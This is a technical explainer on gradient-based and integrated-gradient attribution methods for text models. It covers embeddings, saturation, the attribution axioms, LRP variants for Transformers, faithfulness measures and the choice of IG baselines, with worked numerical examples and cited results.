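# Gradient and Integrated-Gradient Attribution for Text: From Token Embeddings to Token Scores

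## How gradients turn into scores for input tokens

Gradient attribution methods explain one output of a neural network for one input by giving each part of the input an attribution score, a number for how much that part contributed to the output. They compute the scores from the gradient, which lists the rate at which the output changes as each input value changes by a very small amount. Training software already computes gradients to adjust a network's weights, so these methods need little extra code and no change to the network.

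The methods came to text from image recognition. An image is a grid of brightness values, so a pixel can be made slightly brighter and the result is still an image. A language model takes in tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, often words or pieces of words, and these can't be changed slightly. Researchers therefore take the gradient with respect to the vectors that the model looks up for the tokens.

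### From a sentence to an output

When a sentiment classifier processes the review "the movie was good", a tokenizer first splits the text into four tokens and replaces each with its position in the vocabulary, say 12, 845, 31 and 207. The model then looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table with one vector per vocabulary entry. The values in this table are learned during training, along with the model's other weights. The movie-review classifier in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014) had a vocabulary of 29,493 words and ten numbers per embedding; large language models use thousands of numbers per embedding. After the lookup, the network's layers turn the four embeddings into a raw score for "positive", called a logit, and a final function converts the logit into a probability between 0 and 1.

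A derivative requires an input that can change by a tiny amount, but a token ID, such as 207 for "good", can only change in whole steps. Even a whole step would measure nothing useful, because the order of the vocabulary carries no meaning and token 208 may be "tractor". The embedding of "good" can change by tiny amounts. The layers after the lookup accept any vector of the right length, and the output varies smoothly with that vector almost everywhere. However, only 29,493 points in the embedding space belong to words, and no text produces the other vectors, even though the network can process them.

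Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas also showed how to carry the derivative back through the lookup. They represented each word as a one-hot vector, a column of zeros with a single 1 at the word's position in the vocabulary. Multiplying the embedding table by this column picks out the word's embedding. If we treat the 1 as a number that can vary, the derivative of the output with respect to it equals the dot product of the word's embedding with the gradient at that embedding. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.) This derivative measures how fast the output changes with "slightly more of this word", although actual tokens are discrete.

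### The gradient, and the gradient times the input

Most text papers build on an image paper, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). It approximated a network's score for a class, near a given image, with the best-fitting linear function, and used the size of each pixel's coefficient as its importance. Those coefficients are the gradient, and one backward pass computes all of them. A few months later, *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (Denil, Demiraj and colleagues, 2014) applied the technique to words and sentences to pick out the sentences that best summarise a movie review.

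Their follow-up paper included an early test of gradient scores. A separate, simpler classifier reached 83.04% accuracy on full reviews, 82.84% on only the fifth of the sentences with the highest scores, and 73.20% on a random fifth. So the high-scoring sentences carried the sentiment, but the test is weaker evidence that the original network relied on them, because a different model did the classifying.

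For the formulas, write F for the output, x₁, …, xₙ for the embeddings of the n tokens, and d for the count of numbers in each embedding. The gradient at token i is

gᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ

which is again a vector of d numbers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, took the absolute value of each of these numbers and drew them as heatmaps. To get a single score per token, one can take the length of gᵢ. Gradient times input instead takes the dot product

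gᵢ · xᵢ

Suppose "good" has the two-dimensional embedding (0.5, 1.2) and the gradient there is (2.0, −0.5). The length of the gradient, about 2.06, measures how sensitive the output is to this embedding and can never be negative. Gradient times input is 0.5 × 2.0 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. This product can be positive or negative, and it estimates how much the embedding adds to the output. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe it as a first-order approximation of the effect of setting the input to zero. In a linear model the approximation is exact, because each input's contribution is its weight times its value.

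Because neural networks are far from linear, gradients can miss words that decide the output. Li and colleagues found an example in sentiment classification. On "I hate the movie", all three of their models gave the word "hate" a high gradient. On "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", their simplest recurrent network (a network that processes a text word by word) had high gradients only in the second clause. Yet it correctly classified the full sentence as very negative, and it classified the second clause on its own as positive, so the first clause must have decided the output despite its near-zero gradients. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives may be too rough for highly nonlinear cases.

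### Integrated gradients and the problem of saturation

One known way for a gradient to miss an important input is saturation: the output has risen as far as it will go and has become flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example,

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU, a standard building block of networks, returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 its gradient is 0. Gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0 as well, although without x the output would be 0 and not 1.

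Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), collects gradients on the way to the input as well as at the input. It needs a baseline b, a reference input that stands for missing information; for text they used embeddings of all zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα

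Here gᵢ(z) is the gradient at token i when the whole text has the embeddings z, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. All tokens move together. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m steps, each a point on the line at which it computes one gradient:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ gᵢ(b + (k/m)(x − b))

In the example, with the baseline at 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 1/2 and the input changes by 2, so IG gives x a score of 1. The sum used to estimate this score gets closer to it as the number of steps grows. With five steps, the gradients at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the estimate is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. It rises to 0.96 with 25 steps and 0.992 with 125. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough in practice to come within 5%, though they used 100 to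 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear.

Occlusion, which deletes each token and measures the change in output, works in the one-variable example, where removing x lowers the output from 1 to 0. It fails when either of two inputs can produce the same output alone. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network in which either of two inputs, each equal to 1, is enough to saturate the output. The function min(1, i₁ + i₂) behaves this way. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both a score of 0, and the gradients at the input are 0 too. IG from a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input a score of 1/2, because each has a gradient of 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the rest. A review that contains both "superb" and "excellent" could plausibly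 saturate a classifier in the same way.

Large networks do saturate. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports an experiment that scaled images down towards black and fed them to Inception, an image classifier. For most images, the output had already flattened at a fifth of full brightness. The raw class scores flattened too, so the final probability function was not the only cause. The experiment used images, so it does not show how often text models saturate or how early on the path they do.

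### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG mainly by listing properties that any reasonable attribution method should have and checking which methods have them. They did not rely mainly on experiments because they had found no experimental test that could show whether a bad result came from the attribution method, the model, or side effects of altering the data.

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. If a classifier gives 0.95 for a review and 0.50 for the baseline, the scores of all the tokens must sum to 0.45. IG satisfies this because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let h(α) = F(b + α(x − b)) be the output at position α on the path. By the chain rule, its slope is

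h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) · gᵢ(b + α(x − b))

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the IG scores. Integrating the left-hand side gives h(1) − h(0), which is F(x) − F(b). The argument still holds for networks with ReLU kinks, because the kinks take up no length on a typical path. Completeness also lets us check whether we used enough steps, by measuring the gap between the sum of the computed scores and the required total. This gap is called the convergence delta. In the five-step example, the scores sum to 0.8 but completeness requires 1, so the gap is 0.2.

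Sensitivity has two parts. First, if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this condition at x = 2 above. Second, a feature that the function does not depend on must get a score of zero.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same scores, even if their internal structures differ. Some methods violate this, including DeepLIFT, from two papers by Shrikumar and colleagues, which passes differences from a reference input, rather than gradients, backwards through the layers. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that both compute max(0, x₁ − 1 − max(0, x₂)) wherever x₁ is not negative, and DeepLIFT scored them differently at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1. IG from a baseline of zero gives 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂ in both networks,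 which sum to the output of 1. The negative score means that x₂ lowered the output.

Completeness alone is a weak constraint, since a rule that assigned the whole difference to the first token would satisfy it. Together with linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores), the axioms leave only methods that integrate gradients along a path or average such integrals over several paths. The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but averages over several paths can do so too, and they can disagree with IG. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), IG assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, assigns 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results somewhat subjective. None of the axioms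 is specific to language or requires the points on the path to resemble text.

### Classifiers and text generators

The formulas require a single number F, whose source depends on the kind of model. BERT, an encoder, processes a whole text at once, so its internal vector for a token depends on the words on both sides. When fine-tuned as a classifier, it produces one score per class. A generative model such as GPT scores every vocabulary entry as the possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A 50-token answer takes 50 such predictions, and each generated token becomes an input to the later predictions.

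Much of the older evidence concerns classifiers. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tested BERT and two closely related models on the sentiment of short texts and reviews. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used BERT and an LSTM (a recurrent network) on sentiment and toxicity. But Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, studied gradient scores for language models, and Li and colleagues had already plotted gradients for a network that reproduced its input sentence word by word. As that network's output grew longer, the source sentence's influence faded and the words already produced became the main influence. A two-way sentiment classifier has no such shift, which is a good reason to be cautious about applying its results to generated text.

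### The measures that tests report

Faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what the output depends on. Most tests of it alter the text according to the scores and measure the change in the probability of the predicted class.

- Log-odds, as Sanyal and Ren use the term, is the average logarithm of the probability after masking the top-scored words divided by the probability before; lower (more negative) is better.
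- Comprehensiveness, as DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) define it in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, is the fall in probability when the top-scored tokens are removed; higher is better.
- Sufficiency is the fall in probability when only the top-scored tokens are kept; lower is better.
- AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, averages either of those falls over several cut-offs, in ERASER the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, and the better direction is that of the measure it averages.

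Suppose a classifier's probability for its predicted class is 0.95 on a full review, 0.60 without the top-scored words, and 0.90 on those words alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. If masking has the same effect as removal, log-odds is ln(0.60/0.95), about −0.46. Sanyal and Ren define comprehensiveness with the opposite sign in an appendix, but their results follow the ERASER convention. A weakness of all these measures is that a text with words missing may be unlike anything the model was trained on.

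### What the formulas leave open

Two people can report "gradient scores" for the same model and sentence and disagree completely. In one example from Bastings and colleagues, which uses a BERT sentiment classifier, the token "eastwood" gets the highest score in the sentence from the length of the gradient, the lowest from gradient times input, and a middling one from IG. Some of that disagreement comes from the methods themselves, and the rest comes from settings that their formulas don't specify.

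IG needs a baseline, and text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. Candidates include the all-zero embedding and the embedding of a padding or mask token. IG also needs a path from the baseline to the input. A straight line passes through points that don't correspond to any word, so Sanyal and Ren proposed bent paths that stay closer to real word embeddings. Finally, each token has d values, one per embedding dimension, which must be reduced to a single score. Bastings and colleagues found that researchers use the sum of absolute values, the vector's length, the mean, and the dot product with the input embedding. Only the last two preserve a sign.

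The unit of text to score is also a choice. Tokenizers split rarer words into pieces, so each piece gets its own score, but readers usually want to know about a whole word or phrase.

The last choice is the attribution target, the single number F whose gradient is taken. For a classifier, the main options are the logit and the probability. When Simonyan and colleagues generated images typical of a class, they maximised the raw class score, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Bastings and colleagues mention the opposite argument, that the logit lacks information about how the class compares with the others. For a generative model, one must also choose which generated tokens to explain, and whether to explain them one at a time or as a whole.

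## What a gradient means for a word that can only be swapped whole

The gradient of any output at the embedding of "good" describes the effect of tiny changes to that embedding that no edit to the text can produce. But readers of attribution scores usually want to know what the model would have produced if "good" had been missing, or if the reviewer had written "bad".

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn this difference into a testable condition. A set of scores can be used to predict how much an edit will change the output, and running the edited text through the model gives the actual change. The scores are adequate for that kind of edit if the two changes differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. A gradient can meet this condition if the model is close to linear over the whole distance of the edit. Ordinary training does not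 encourage such linearity, and Madsen and colleagues add that a user may be unable to find out how linear a finished model is. They have an interest in the weaknesses of gradients because their paper promotes a model they trained to be interpretable, but this objection follows from basic calculus.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Suppose position i holds token t, with embedding e_t, and we want the effect of putting token w there instead. Near a given point, a smooth function is roughly its value at the point plus the dot product of its gradient with the move. The move here is e_w − e_t, so

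F(text with w) − F(text with t) ≈ (e_w − e_t) · gᵢ

In the earlier example, "good" has the embedding (0.5, 1.2) and the gradient (2.0, −0.5). If "bad" has the embedding (−0.6, 0.9), swapping "good" for "bad" changes the embedding by (−1.1, −0.3), and the estimated change in the output is −2.2 + 0.15 = −2.05. For a swap to "great", with the embedding (0.8, 1.0), the estimate is +0.7.

Gradient times input is the same estimate, with the sign reversed, for a swap to the all-zero vector, which usually isn't the embedding of any word. It also depends on where the zero point lies. If we add the vector (1, 0) to every embedding in the table and subtract it in the next layer, the model's outputs stay the same, but gradient times input for "good" rises from 0.4 to 2.4. The estimate for a swap between two words doesn't change, because the added vector cancels in e_w − e_t.

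One-hot vectors give the same formula, because the derivative for the entry of a word w is e_w · gᵢ even if w does not occur in the text. Replacing t with w lowers the entry for t from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for w from 0 to 1, so the estimate is the derivative for w minus the derivative for t. For "bad" and "good" these derivatives are −1.65 and 0.4, which again gives −2.05. One backward pass and a multiplication by the embedding table therefore give an estimate for every vocabulary entry at every position.

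Measuring the real effect of each swap takes one run of the model. With the 29,493-word vocabulary of Denil and colleagues' classifier, the review "the movie was good" has 117,968 possible single-word swaps. The problem is smaller for RNA, which has only four letters, but testing every single-letter change in a sequence of length L still takes 3L runs. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, which concerns models that classify RNA sequences, treats these runs as the gold standard but uses gradient approximations because so many runs are needed.

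### Where the estimate goes wrong

The error of a first-order estimate grows faster than the estimate itself. Its leading part is

½ (e_w − e_t)ᵀ H (e_w − e_t)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at the embedding. Doubling the distance doubles the estimate but quadruples this error. In most uses of calculus one can take a smaller step, but no swap is shorter than the distance to the nearest other word. The points in between may also be far from any real embedding, in regions where training did little to shape the model's output.

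Saturation makes the estimate too small. Suppose a classifier's logit for "positive" is 4, a probability of 0.982, and a swap lowers it to −4, a probability of 0.018. The probability's slope at the starting point is about 0.0177 per unit of logit, so the estimated fall is 8 × 0.0177 ≈ 0.14, while the actual fall is 0.96. For the same swap, an estimate of the change in the logit could be exactly right. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) includes second derivatives in its scores because the gradient can be close to zero even when a large change matters. In a completely flat region, the second derivatives are also zero.

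Because tokens interact, gradient estimates that are exact for each single swap can be wrong when added together. A classifier might compute F = s × q, where s is −1 for "not" and 1 for "very", and q is 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". The phrase "not good" scores −1. Replacing "not" with "very" raises the output by 2, and so does replacing "good" with "bad". The gradient predicts both changes correctly because F is linear in s and in q separately. Adding the two predictions gives a rise of 4 for "very bad", but that phrase also scores −1, so the actual change is 0.

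Outside research on attacks, few studies seem to test the swap estimate against actual swaps. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made a related comparison, masking tokens instead of swapping them. They fine-tuned BERT to classify sentiment, masked one token at a time, and recorded the change in the logit. For each text, they correlated these changes with the tokens' attribution scores. The average correlation for IG was −0.05 on SST, which consists of single sentences from movie reviews, and 0.00 on the longer reviews of IMDB.

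I would not take these figures at face value. IG measures the effect of moving to a baseline embedding, while You and colleagues hid the token altogether. They also scaled each text's scores to add up to one. If they divided signed scores by a negative total, this reversed the order of the scores and could have pulled the average correlation towards zero. They did not test the swap estimate or any other score from a single ordinary gradient. Even so, I would not assume that an IG score predicts the effect of hiding a word without checking it on the model at hand.

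### How normalization layers cancel gradient times input

BERT, GPT and most other current language models are Transformers, which contain normalization layers that bring each token's vector to a standard size. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and then divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm only divides by their root mean square. Doubling the vector before either layer doesn't change the result, apart from the effect of a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero.

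This property has an awkward consequence. If f(cx) = f(x) for every positive c, then the derivative of f(cx) with respect to c is zero, and at c = 1 the chain rule gives

x · ∇f(x) = 0

If multiplying x by a positive constant leaves f(x) unchanged, Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions implies that gradient times input, summed over coordinates, is zero, however strongly f depends on x. For example, f(x) = x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²) equals 0.6 at (3, 4), and its gradient there is (0.128, −0.096). The two products are 0.384 and −0.384, which cancel, even though setting x₁ to 0 would lower the output from 0.6 to 0. The gradient's length is 0.16, so a score based on length still reflects the dependence. The estimated effect of replacing token t with token w, (e_w − e_t) · g, can also be nonzero, and it reduces to e_w · g because e_t · g is zero.

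How much this matters depends on the architecture. BERT adds a position vector and a segment vector to each token's embedding and immediately normalizes the sum. Gradient times input for that sum is therefore zero at every token, up to the effect of ε. For the token's embedding alone, it equals the negative of the same product for the position and segment vectors combined, so it is a poor measure of what the word contributed. Using the vectors just after this normalization avoids the problem at that layer.

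Many generative models normalize the input to each block of layers, while a skip connection carries the unnormalized vector around the block. Rescaling a token's embedding therefore doesn't change the output of the first attention block. As a result, the path through that block contributes nothing to the token's gradient times input, which comes entirely from the skip connection.

### Conservation and changed backward rules

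Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, traced the failures of gradient times input to particular layers. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a framework that starts from the value of the output and passes it backwards, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. The total should stay the same from layer to layer, a requirement called conservation. Gradient times input fits into this framework. If R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ for any number xᵢ inside the network, the chain rule gives

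R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ/yⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

where the yⱼ are the outputs of the layer that receives xᵢ. One can then compare the totals on the two sides of each layer.

Ali and colleagues showed that LayerNorm shrinks the total to ε/(ε + Var[x]) of its size. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, about a millionth is left. If ε is neglected, the total is exactly zero, by Euler's theorem.

Attention breaks conservation in a less drastic way. An attention head computes each output as a weighted average, yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼxᵢ. It obtains the weights pᵢⱼ by comparing tokens, which gives raw matching scores qᵢⱼ, and applying a softmax, a function that makes the weights positive and their sum 1. A token therefore affects the output both as part of the average and through the weights. When the vectors and matching scores average to zero under the weights, the total of gradient times input changes by

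2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x) · ∂F/∂yⱼ

where Covⱼ is the covariance between the matching scores and the token vectors. It is unlikely to be zero, because the scores depend on the vectors. Some attention heads then count for too much in the explanation and others for too little.

To fix this, Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants during the backward pass. In code, this means calling "detach" on each of them and then computing gradient times input as usual. In the example at (3, 4), the divisor stays fixed at 5, so the function becomes x₁/5 and the scores are 0.6 and 0, which now add up to the output, 0.6.

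The drawback is that these are gradients of a different function, so (e_w − e_t) · g, computed with a changed gradient, no longer gives the first-order effect of a swap in the real model. A word also receives no credit for changing how much attention other words get, even if that is its main role in the sentence.

Ali and colleagues tested their rules by starting from a text made up entirely of unknown-word tokens and restoring the real words in order of their scores. They recorded the probability of the correct class along the way and took the area under the curve, so a higher value means that the most useful words came back sooner. On SST-2, a two-class version of SST, the results were:

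| Order of restoring words | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 |
| Plain gradient times input | 0.847 |
| Attention weights held constant | 0.855 |
| LayerNorm divisor held constant | 0.907 |
| Both held constant | 0.908 |

Nearly all of the improvement on this dataset came from the normalization rule. But plain gradient times input was already far better than chance, and it beat the strongest attention-based method in the comparison on five of the seven text datasets. Its scores ranked the words fairly well even though they did not add up to the output.

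### AttnLRP and later results

Holding the attention weights constant leaves part of the model unexplained. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, kept the constant divisor in the normalization layers but derived rules for passing relevance through the attention weights as well. Where the network multiplies two numbers, each receives half of the relevance. For a softmax with inputs xᵢ and outputs sᵢ, the rule is

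R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ Σⱼ R(sⱼ))

which is what gradient times input gives for that layer. It does not conserve the total over the inputs. Achtibat and colleagues accept this because a softmax whose inputs are all zero still produces equal weights, so part of its output isn't due to its inputs.

AttnLRP also passes relevance unchanged through activation functions, which turn one number into another. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early LRP code for Transformers left out this step and applied special rules only inside the attention blocks. Even with its added rules, AttnLRP needs only one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP to forecasting models and expresses the procedure as the input times a modified gradient.

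Achtibat and colleagues tested next-word prediction on Wikipedia text with LLaMA 2-7B. They replaced tokens in order from highest score to lowest, then from lowest to highest, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. AttnLRP scored 10.93, compared with 7.85 for the rules of Ali and colleagues, which later papers call CP-LRP, and 4.05 for IG. Plain gradient times input scored 0.18, with an uncertainty of 0.13, which was hard to distinguish from the −0.07 for a random order.

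You et al. found two weaknesses in AttnLRP. One is that its scores can depend on how a programmer arranges a calculation, which violates implementation invariance. For example, the product x₁x₂x₃ at the values 2, 3 and 4 is 24. If the program multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, halving the relevance at each multiplication gives scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Plain gradient times input gives each number a score of 24 in both cases. That matches the loss from setting the number to zero, but the scores add up to 72. For a product, no scores can both add up to the output and match the effect of removing each factor, so conservation (scores adding up to the output) is not evidence that scores predict the effect of removals.

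AttnLRP's other weakness appeared in the masking experiment with BERT. On SST, its scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the real effects of masking, compared with 0.52 for CP-LRP. On IMDB the two were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. The softmax rule is the cause, according to You and colleagues. When several matching scores are large but similar, the attention weights look flat, and a local derivative is a poor predictor of what would happen if one of the tokens were removed. Leaving out the softmax rule helped most in the middle and later layers. However, when they removed words in order of score on SST, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP, so the better method depends on whether one wants a good ranking or scores proportional to the effects.

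*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes LRP easier to apply by attaching its rules to the individual operations that training software records, which reduces the need for special code for each architecture. This automation does not by itself settle which order of multiplication should determine the scores.

### The case for local sensitivity

Local sensitivity is a legitimate quantity as long as it isn't presented as the effect of deleting a word. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) interprets the length of the gradient as the largest change in the output, per unit of distance, that a very small move of the embedding can cause. For "good", with a gradient of length 2.06, a move of 0.01 can change the output by at most about 0.0206. Computing this length requires no baseline or replacement word. But the largest change occurs in the direction of the gradient, where there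 may be no word.

It is also fast. In an example that Liu and colleagues timed on a single workstation graphics card, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027 seconds. The backward pass was so fast partly because they computed gradients only for the embeddings, not for the model's weights.

Their experiments suggest that such scores can rank tokens well. They replaced the highest-scored 5 to 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct next token. With the three-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2 on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word depends on earlier sentences, the log-probability fell by an average of 1.16 when tokens were chosen by the length of the logit's gradient, 1.12 by gradient times input, 0.69 by IG, and 0.23 at random.

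This test removes groups of tokens and never compares one token's score with the size of that token's own effect, so good results on it are not enough to support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that local sensitivity is a reliable proxy for causal relevance. The results are also in some tension with the near-random performance of gradient times input in Achtibat and colleagues' Wikipedia test. The two tests used different models, texts and measures, and it is unclear which of these explains the gap.

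A sensible compromise for studying particular swaps is to use the gradient as a filter. One backward pass estimates the effects of all 117,968 swaps in the four-word review, and running the model on the 50 with the largest estimates shows how many of those effects are real. The 50 will not include swaps whose effects the gradient wrongly estimates as near zero, so testing a saturated classifier also requires some randomly chosen swaps.

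## Choosing the baseline that stands for missing text

IG compares the whole text with a baseline meant to stand for missing text, whereas a swap estimate compares one word with a particular replacement. Researchers have tried several embeddings as the baseline, and the choice can change a word's score from positive to negative.

Take the linear model F(x) = w · x with w = (1, 2), and a text of one word with the embedding (2, 1). The gradient is w everywhere, so IG reduces to w · (x − b):

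| Baseline b | x − b | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 4 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (3, 1) | (−1, 0) | −1 |

All three scores are correct. The output is 4 at the word and 0, 3 and 5 at the baselines, so completeness requires scores of 4, 1 and −1. Because each score is relative to a different baseline, readers can learn little from a score without knowing which baseline it uses.

A token whose embedding equals the baseline always scores 0, because IG multiplies the average gradient by xᵢ − bᵢ. If the baseline is the token for unknown words, every word outside the vocabulary scores 0, even if the classifier has learned that such words predict a positive review. Padding and mask baselines cause this problem less often because ordinary text doesn't contain those tokens.

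### The candidates

| Baseline | What it stands for | Which models have it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | No signal | All, though it is usually no token's embedding |
| Padding token | Filler that brings texts in a batch to equal length | Most encoders and some generative models |
| Mask token | A word that is present but hidden | BERT and its relatives, diffusion language models |
| Unknown-word token | A word outside the vocabulary | Word-level models and BERT; byte-level tokenizers don't need one |
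| Mean embedding | An average vocabulary entry | All |
| Random embeddings, averaged over draws | Some other word or vector | All |
| Maximum-entropy input | A text that leaves the model undecided | All, after a search |

Sundararajan and colleagues set two conditions for a baseline. The model's output at the baseline should be near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output being explained. The baseline should also carry no signal of its own, because its features could otherwise show up in the scores. For text, they recommended the zero vector because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, and zero is the shortest possible length. They conceded that the zero vector, unlike a black image, is not a valid input. Their text models were a convolutional question classifier and an LSTM-based translation system. The argument for the zero vector is weaker for Transformers,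 because normalization removes much of the effect of an embedding's length.

The near-zero condition also needs care with two-way classifiers. If F is the probability of "positive", the neutral value is 0.5, and a value of 0.02 at the baseline means the classifier is almost certain of "negative".

IG from the zero vector also shares a weakness of gradient times input. Adding the same vector to every embedding changes the scores, even if the next layer subtracts that vector and the outputs stay the same. The padding, mask and mean embeddings would shift by the same amount as the word embeddings, so scores from those baselines would not change.

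De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, object that zeroing an input assumes the zero vector carries no information. Their method, DiffMask, learns a baseline vector together with a small network that selects which tokens to replace with it. Training aims to replace as many tokens as possible while keeping the model's output nearly the same. The learned vector could also serve as a baseline for IG, and DiffMask trains it on partial mixtures of token and baseline as well as on full replacements. However, the vector depends on the training data and on the network that selects the tokens.

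Padding has a different problem. Models normally ignore padded positions, so they learn little about what the padding embedding means, but an IG baseline puts it in positions that the model does read. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, prefers the mask token, arguing that the padding embedding is untrained and might by chance lie close to a meaningful word. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer the mask token, but because they suspect that training has changed the padding embedding. Enguehard also writes the padding embedding as a row of zeros, which can't be true of every model, because Bastings and colleagues found that IG on BERT gave different results for padding and zero baselines.

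The mask token comes from BERT's pre-training, in which the model predicts the words that masks replace. Enguehard argues that because the mask can replace any word, its embedding should ideally be equally close to every word. However, a mask still stands for a word, which the model predicts from context. If a mask follows "the movie was", the model will predict an adjective, so a score from this baseline compares "good" with whatever the context already suggests.

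A classifier may also have seen few mask tokens since pre-training. Bastings and colleagues tested LIME, a method that replaces random sets of words with a placeholder token and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. On BERT, LIME usually did better when the placeholder was the unknown-word token than when it was the mask token. They suggest this is because fine-tuning for classification includes unknown words but no masks.

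The mean embedding can be computed for every model but may be far from any word's embedding. One can also run IG from many random baselines and average the scores. These baselines can be random vectors, such as draws from a uniform distribution, or the embeddings of random tokens, which a text could actually produce. In a linear model, averaging gives the same scores as a single baseline at the mean of the draws. In other models it generally doesn't. For example, for F(x) = x² at x = 2, baselines of −1 and 1 each give a score of 3, while their mean, 0, gives 4. Averaging makes the scores depend less on any one baseline, but 20 draws with 50 steps each require 1,000 gradients.

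A maximum-entropy baseline is an input for which the model spreads its probability evenly over the classes. A search can find one, but a neutral output alone doesn't make an input a good baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can produce an input that scores zero for "elephant", and that artefacts of this input can then appear in the attribution scores. A search over embeddings that need not belong to any words could produce a similarly artificial baseline.

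### Markers and templates that stay fixed

Anyone who computes IG must decide whether the baseline replaces only the text or also the special tokens and template around it. BERT's input has a classification marker before the text and a separator after it. Chat models receive the user's words inside a template with role markers and often a system prompt. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the start and end markers in the baseline for their translation system. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, keep the classification, separator and padding tokens. A token that is kept scores 0 because it is the same in the input and the baseline.

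Keeping one token unchanged in the baseline can change the scores of the others. Suppose F = c × q, where c is the value of a marker, q is the value of a word, and both are 1 in the input. If the baseline sets both to 0, IG gives each a score of 1/2. If the baseline sets only the word to 0 and leaves the marker at 1, the word scores 1.

For a chat model with a fixed template, the scores divide up the difference in output between the full prompt and a blank request in the same template. This works for finding which of the user's words mattered. Finding whether the system prompt mattered requires blanking it in the baseline too. A baseline without the role markers would be far from the inputs a chat model was trained on.

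### Which baseline does best in tests

Enguehard compared padding and mask baselines for plain IG on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, with each model classifying three sets of movie reviews: SST-2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. The mask baseline did better on log-odds, comprehensiveness and sufficiency in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On IMDB, comprehensiveness rose from 0.186 to 0.534 for DistilBERT, from 0.169 to 0.441 for RoBERTa and from 0.117 to 0.302 for BERT. Sanyal and Ren's discretized version of IG, which uses bent paths, had higher comprehensiveness than plain IG in all nine combinations with the padding baseline, but lower in all nine with the mask baseline.

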